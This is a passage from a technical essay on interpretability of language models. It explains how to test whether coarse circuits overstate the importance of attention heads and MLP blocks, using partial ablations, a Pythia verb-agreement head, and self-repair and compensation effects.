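The second search should use different names, sentence templates and wording, and each circuit should then run on the other's prompts. If accuracy drops, the search may have fitted the masks to its training prompts, or the model may handle the two kinds of prompt differently. The second explanation is plausible because Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues' finding that IOI circuits for individual prompts fall into families that follow the sentence template. The transfer test distinguishes these explanations, because neurons specialized for one template should help that template much more than others.

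Averaging over wordings from the start may also help. Zhang and colleagues write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, average the gradients over the paraphrases, and look for directions that the prompts share. They argue that this makes the circuit reflect the task rather than its phrasing. In their main comparisons, the resulting ranking identifies important heads about as well as edge attribution patching does. They do not compare rankings from different sets of paraphrases, so the evidence for stability is indirect. Node pruning could easily use the same idea by training the masks on several phrasings at once.

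#### Removing the circuit and searching again

A stronger version of the completeness test fixes the kept neurons at their altered values and trains the masks again on everything else. If the second search also finds a working circuit, the first circuit is not the only one that works.

A failed second search is harder to interpret. In the example with 11 redundant neurons, the second search would have only five left and would fail, even though 462 circuits pass the original test. Repeating the search from the full model would reveal the alternatives, because each run would probably keep a different six. Every circuit found would have six neurons, and a coarse circuit that counted the whole block would still overstate how many neurons matter, but no single list of six would describe what the model does.

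## Deciding whether a head or block was given too much importance

A coarse circuit can assign a component the right total effect but include neurons that contribute nothing to it. If 500 hidden neurons in a GPT-2 small MLP block produce its entire effect on a task, the block's score is correct even though the other 2,572 neurons play no part. Counting the neurons that survive pruning can't show whether the score is correct, because a count doesn't measure how much each neuron contributes. Measuring that requires ablating parts of the component inside the full model.

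### Three ablations of one component

The test for a head or MLP block uses three runs of the full model on held-out prompts. The first run ablates the whole component, the second ablates only the neurons that pruning kept, and the third ablates only the neurons it dropped. All three use the same replacement values, and the rest of the model runs as usual. The loss in each run is how far the logit difference falls from its normal value, written $L_{\text{all}}$, $L_{\text{kept}}$ and $L_{\text{dropped}}$ respectively.

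The hidden neurons in a block do not feed into one another, and the block's output is a weighted sum of their activations. Ablating the whole block therefore changes its output by exactly the sum of the changes from the two partial ablations. If $L_{\text{all}}$ differs from $L_{\text{kept}} + L_{\text{dropped}}$, the difference comes from how the rest of the model responds. The same is true of a head's channels, because ablating them does not change the head's attention weights.

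Suppose a block has four neurons that add +2.0, +1.5, −1.2 and +0.1 to the logit difference, and that pruning kept the first two. If the rest of the model does not react, the losses are

$$L_{\text{all}} = 2.4, \qquad L_{\text{kept}} = 3.5, \qquad L_{\text{dropped}} = -1.1.$$

The last loss is negative because the model does better without those two neurons. A coarse score of 2.4 understates the combined effect of the two helpful neurons by nearly a third, since the third neuron cancels part of it. If the third neuron contributed −3.5 instead, the block would score 0.1, and a coarse search would probably discard it along with two strong neurons.

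A coarse score can also be too high. If pruning had kept only the first neuron, $L_{\text{kept}}$ would be 2.0, and the block's 2.4 would overstate it. $L_{\text{dropped}}$ would be only 0.4, the net of 1.6 of help and 1.2 of opposition. A small loss from the dropped neurons can therefore mean that they do nothing or that their effects cancel out. Estimating each dropped neuron's effect separately, then ablating the helpful and opposing ones as two groups, can distinguish these cases.

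| $L_{\text{all}}$ | $L_{\text{kept}}$ | $L_{\text{dropped}}$ | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | About the same | Near 0 | The block's score is right, but the kept neurons produce nearly all of it |
| Large | Larger | Negative | Dropped neurons oppose the kept ones, so the score understates the kept ones |
| Large | Small | Large | The dropped neurons do most of the work in the full model, and pruning found another way to do the task |
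| Large | Small | Small | Either group can stand in for the other |
| Small | Small | Small | The task barely depends on the block, or other parts compensate |

A coarse circuit clearly gives the component too much importance only in the last row, and only if nothing else in the model compensates. In the first row, whether the importance was overstated depends on what the circuit was used to claim. "Large" also needs a baseline, such as the loss from ablating as many randomly chosen neurons from the same block as pruning kept.

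### A verb-agreement head in Pythia

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on a real head. They studied how Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers with eight heads each, predicts the verb after prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". The altered prompt changes only whether the subject is singular or plural. They measured the agreement gap, which is the average log ratio of the probability of the right verb form to that of the wrong one. For a single pair of verb forms, this equals the logit difference.

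They scored each head in two ways,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{alt}}}{G - G'},$$

where $G$ is the gap on the normal prompt and $G'$ the gap on the altered one, which is negative. $G_{\text{avg}}$ is the gap after the head's activations take their average values, and $G_{\text{alt}}$ the gap after they take their values from the altered prompt. A necessity of 100% means that the model loses its preference altogether. A sufficiency of 100% means that changing the head alone reverses the preference as fully as changing the subject does. This is a looser use of "sufficient" than the test in which a circuit has to do the task by itself.

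Head 13.7 scored 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency. No other head scored above 15% on both. Yao and colleagues then analyzed head 13.7 with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the head's output so that swapping the activation along it between two prompts changes the answer. They ablated the direction, then everything except the direction, on 192 held-out pairs.

| Part of head 13.7 set to its average | Agreement gap | Loss |
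|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.48 | 0 |
| All 256 channels | 1.15 | 2.33 |
| One direction | 1.01 | 2.47 |
| Everything except that direction | 3.64 | −0.16 |

The two partial losses add up to 2.31, almost exactly the whole head's loss, so the rest of the model reacts little. One direction out of 256 has slightly more effect than the complete head, and the rest of the head works slightly against it. The whole-head score was therefore about right. The direction's high sufficiency (71%) is less surprising because it was trained for swapping. The losses in the table are better evidence, since that training did not involve average values.

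#### Matching neurons to the heads they act through

A neuron that detects a plural subject can influence the verb only if some head carries the information to the last token. Yao and colleagues measured which head does so for each neuron. They gave the neuron its altered value and recorded its sufficiency, then repeated this while holding one head's reading from that token at its normal value. The part of the effect that disappears is the part that runs through the head:

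$$\text{effect through } h = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\ h \text{ held}).$$

To see how much of the head's effect a later neuron passes on, they swapped the head's activation and then restored the neuron to its normal value.

They repeated this at several points in Pythia's training. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training steps, and at that point most of the top-scoring neurons acted through head 15.7. Over the following steps, most of the neurons came to act through head 13.7 instead. Head 15.7's score fell from 49% to 4%, although the model was about as good at the task throughout. Of the 21 neurons that accounted for half the effect at the subject at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end. Ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model ended with different leading heads, which scored from 32% to 88%.

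A head's importance applies only to one model at one point in its training. "Head 13.7 carries the subject's number" fairly describes the final model, but the neurons that detect a plural subject existed before this head mattered much.

#### Eighteen neurons, five of which oppose the answer

Yao and colleagues built a circuit from the final model, consisting of head 13.7 and 18 hidden neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the last token. They drew the neurons from 14 MLP blocks with 114,688 hidden neurons in total. Ablating the head and all 14 blocks at the relevant tokens cut the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.58, while ablating only the circuit cut it to 0.76. When they replaced the values of all the other neurons in those blocks with values from sentences whose subject had the opposite number, the gap barely changed, at 3.54. This is the first pattern in the table of losses, because ablating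 the head and 18 neurons produced about 94% of the drop caused by ablating the head and all 14 blocks.

The result is striking but has limits. The head alone accounts for 2.33 of the circuit's 2.72. The 14 blocks exclude the first MLP block, because ablating it at the subject damaged the model's predictions generally. In Haider and colleagues' circuits, the first block usually keeps more neurons than any other. Yao and colleagues also chose some of the neurons by hand and say the process involved several judgment calls. The circuit worked on new nouns, new verbs and sentences from Wikipedia, but when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", its sufficiency fell from 83% to 42%.

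Five of the eight neurons at the last token push towards the wrong verb. Ablating all five raised the agreement gap by 24.7%, to about 4.3. MLP block 14 contains one of these five and all three neurons that push towards the right verb. A score for the whole block therefore adds up opposing contributions, as in the toy example.

Yao and colleagues kept strong opposing neurons because they wanted the circuit to reflect the model's mechanism. The margin term in Haider and colleagues' loss rewards dropping such neurons. Someone who uses it should expect some negative values of $L_{\text{dropped}}$ and read them as a sign that pruning removed neurons with a real influence on the model's answer.

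### When other parts of the model compensate

Ablating a component measures its importance correctly only if later parts of the model do not compensate for its removal. Later parts sometimes do compensate, as the Backup Name Movers do in the IOI circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reports the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

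They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport a given athlete played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top token, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with values from other prompts and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

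McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of response when they ablated an attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout cannot be the cause. Wang and colleagues had suggested that it was the cause in GPT-2 small.

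If later layers restored 70% of every loss in the toy block, $L_{\text{all}}$ would be 0.72 instead of 2.4 and $L_{\text{kept}}$ would be 1.05 instead of 3.5. Both would look minor, but their ratio would be unchanged. Real compensation is less regular. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and defined self-repair as the change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes ablating a head with a positive direct effect improved the model's prediction.

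Irregular compensation can look like cancellation. Suppose later heads compensate when the whole block is removed but not when only the kept neurons are removed. Then $L_{\text{all}}$ will be smaller than $L_{\text{kept}}$ even if no neuron in the block opposes the answer. Measuring $L_{\text{dropped}}$ helps to tell the two apart. With cancellation, $L_{\text{dropped}}$ is negative and $L_{\text{kept}} + L_{\text{dropped}}$ equals $L_{\text{all}}$, whereas with compensation, $L_{\text{dropped}}$ can be zero or positive and the sum is greater than $L_{\text{all}}$.

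#### Compensation from the normalisation step

Rushing and Nanda estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Before the model turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the change in a token's score is

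$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, and $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Then

$$\Delta = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21,$$

so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's effect.

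The logit difference is much less sensitive to this. The same formula applies to the difference between two scores, and when that difference is 3.5, the first term is only 0.07. The choice of ablation also matters. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined in detail, zero ablation shrank the divisor on every token they tested, while ablation with values from other text shrank it on about 91% of tokens.

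#### Adjacent layers that undo each other

Newer work suggests that some of this happens even without any damage to the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream in intact models, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, which means that if the two contributions have the same length, the second removes about a fifth of the first.

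When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer changed the strength of its correction. Ablating a layer in Llama therefore removes both its contribution and the correction that would have followed, so the loss is smaller than the layer's direct effect even though no backup component has taken over.

They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, so results from GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to how much an ablation understates a component in Llama. In GPT-2 small, however, the Backup Name Movers can still compensate for an ablation.

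#### Allowing for compensation

One remedy is to measure direct effects as well as losses, by holding every later component and the divisor at their normal values. The three losses then always add up, because nothing can change in response. But this misses any influence that runs through later components, and the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit have most of their effect that way.

Another option is to run the three ablations twice, once in the full model and once in the coarse circuit with everything outside it fixed at its values on the altered prompt. Components outside the circuit cannot compensate in the second set of runs, so if the losses are much larger there, the full model has backups that the circuit leaves out. When the backups are known, as they are for the Name Movers, one can ablate them together with the component.

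### Removable is not the same as unused

In the first version of their study, Haider and colleagues wrote that many neurons that coarse methods treat as important are "actually irrelevant", but in the final version they call them "unnecessary". "Unnecessary" is the better word because their experiment shows that a circuit can do the task while those neurons carry the wrong information. It does not show that the full model ignores them when they carry the right information.

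The Name Mover heads are an example at a larger scale, because GPT-2 small normally copies the right name through them but loses little without them. The five opposing neurons in Pythia also affect every answer in which they are active, yet the model does better without them. Pruning can remove redundant neurons too, and which ones it removes depends on which of several working sets it happens to keep. McGrath and colleagues suggest that models may even be most likely to withstand the ablation of important components, because they compensate for the loss.

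Pruning alone doesn't provide enough evidence to call a neuron irrelevant. The neuron's direct effect on the answer should be close to zero in the normal run, and ablating it, alone or with the other dropped neurons, should change little. Its effect should also stay small after the kept neurons are ablated, which would rule out a backup role. A neuron that passes all these tests can still matter for another task, so it can only be called irrelevant to the prompts tested.

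### What a coarse circuit claims

Researchers who agree on all of these measurements can still disagree about whether a coarse circuit was wrong, because they take the circuit to mean different things.

Haider and colleagues treat a circuit as a claim about which parts of the model do the task. They argue that functions do not line up with whole heads and blocks, so a method that must include or exclude whole components will include neurons with no function in the task. The evidence from MLP blocks supports them. In Pythia, replacing the values of nearly all 114,688 hidden neurons with values from other sentences left verb agreement intact. Their reading is also safer for anyone who plans to edit a block.

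A researcher who studies heads could reply that a claim about a head's role does not imply that every channel matters. A Name Mover attends to a name and copies it to the output, whether the copying takes 64 channels or ten. The three ablations of head 13.7 support this reply, because ablating the whole head has nearly the same effect as ablating the single direction.

The reply works less well for MLP blocks. Researchers can inspect and describe a head's attention pattern, but a circuit diagram that includes "MLP block 14" usually gives the block no role. Block 14 in Pythia contains neurons that push in opposite directions, so no single role would describe it. A paper that reports the size of its circuit as a result is also making a claim about how much of the model the task needs, so the number of unneeded neurons is a fair objection.

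Others doubt that whole heads or single channels are the right units, and look instead for directions spread over many channels. In head 13.7, for example, the one direction that carries the subject's number could be spread over all 256 channels, because a head's axes are arbitrary. A head that keeps two thirds of its channels after pruning, as many do in Haider and colleagues' circuits, could therefore be using dozens of directions or only one.

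Unlike neurons, directions have to be found for each task. Yao and colleagues searched for a single direction, so their success shows that one is enough for agreement, but not how many the head uses for everything else. They also found that the direction for number seemed to change from layer to layer, as MLP blocks wrote more information about number into the residual stream. Inside MLP blocks, where the architecture fixes the axes, 18 hidden neurons gave a compact account of the same behaviour. The case for directions is therefore strongest for heads, where it makes channel counts hard to interpret but gives no reason to doubt the head's overall effect.
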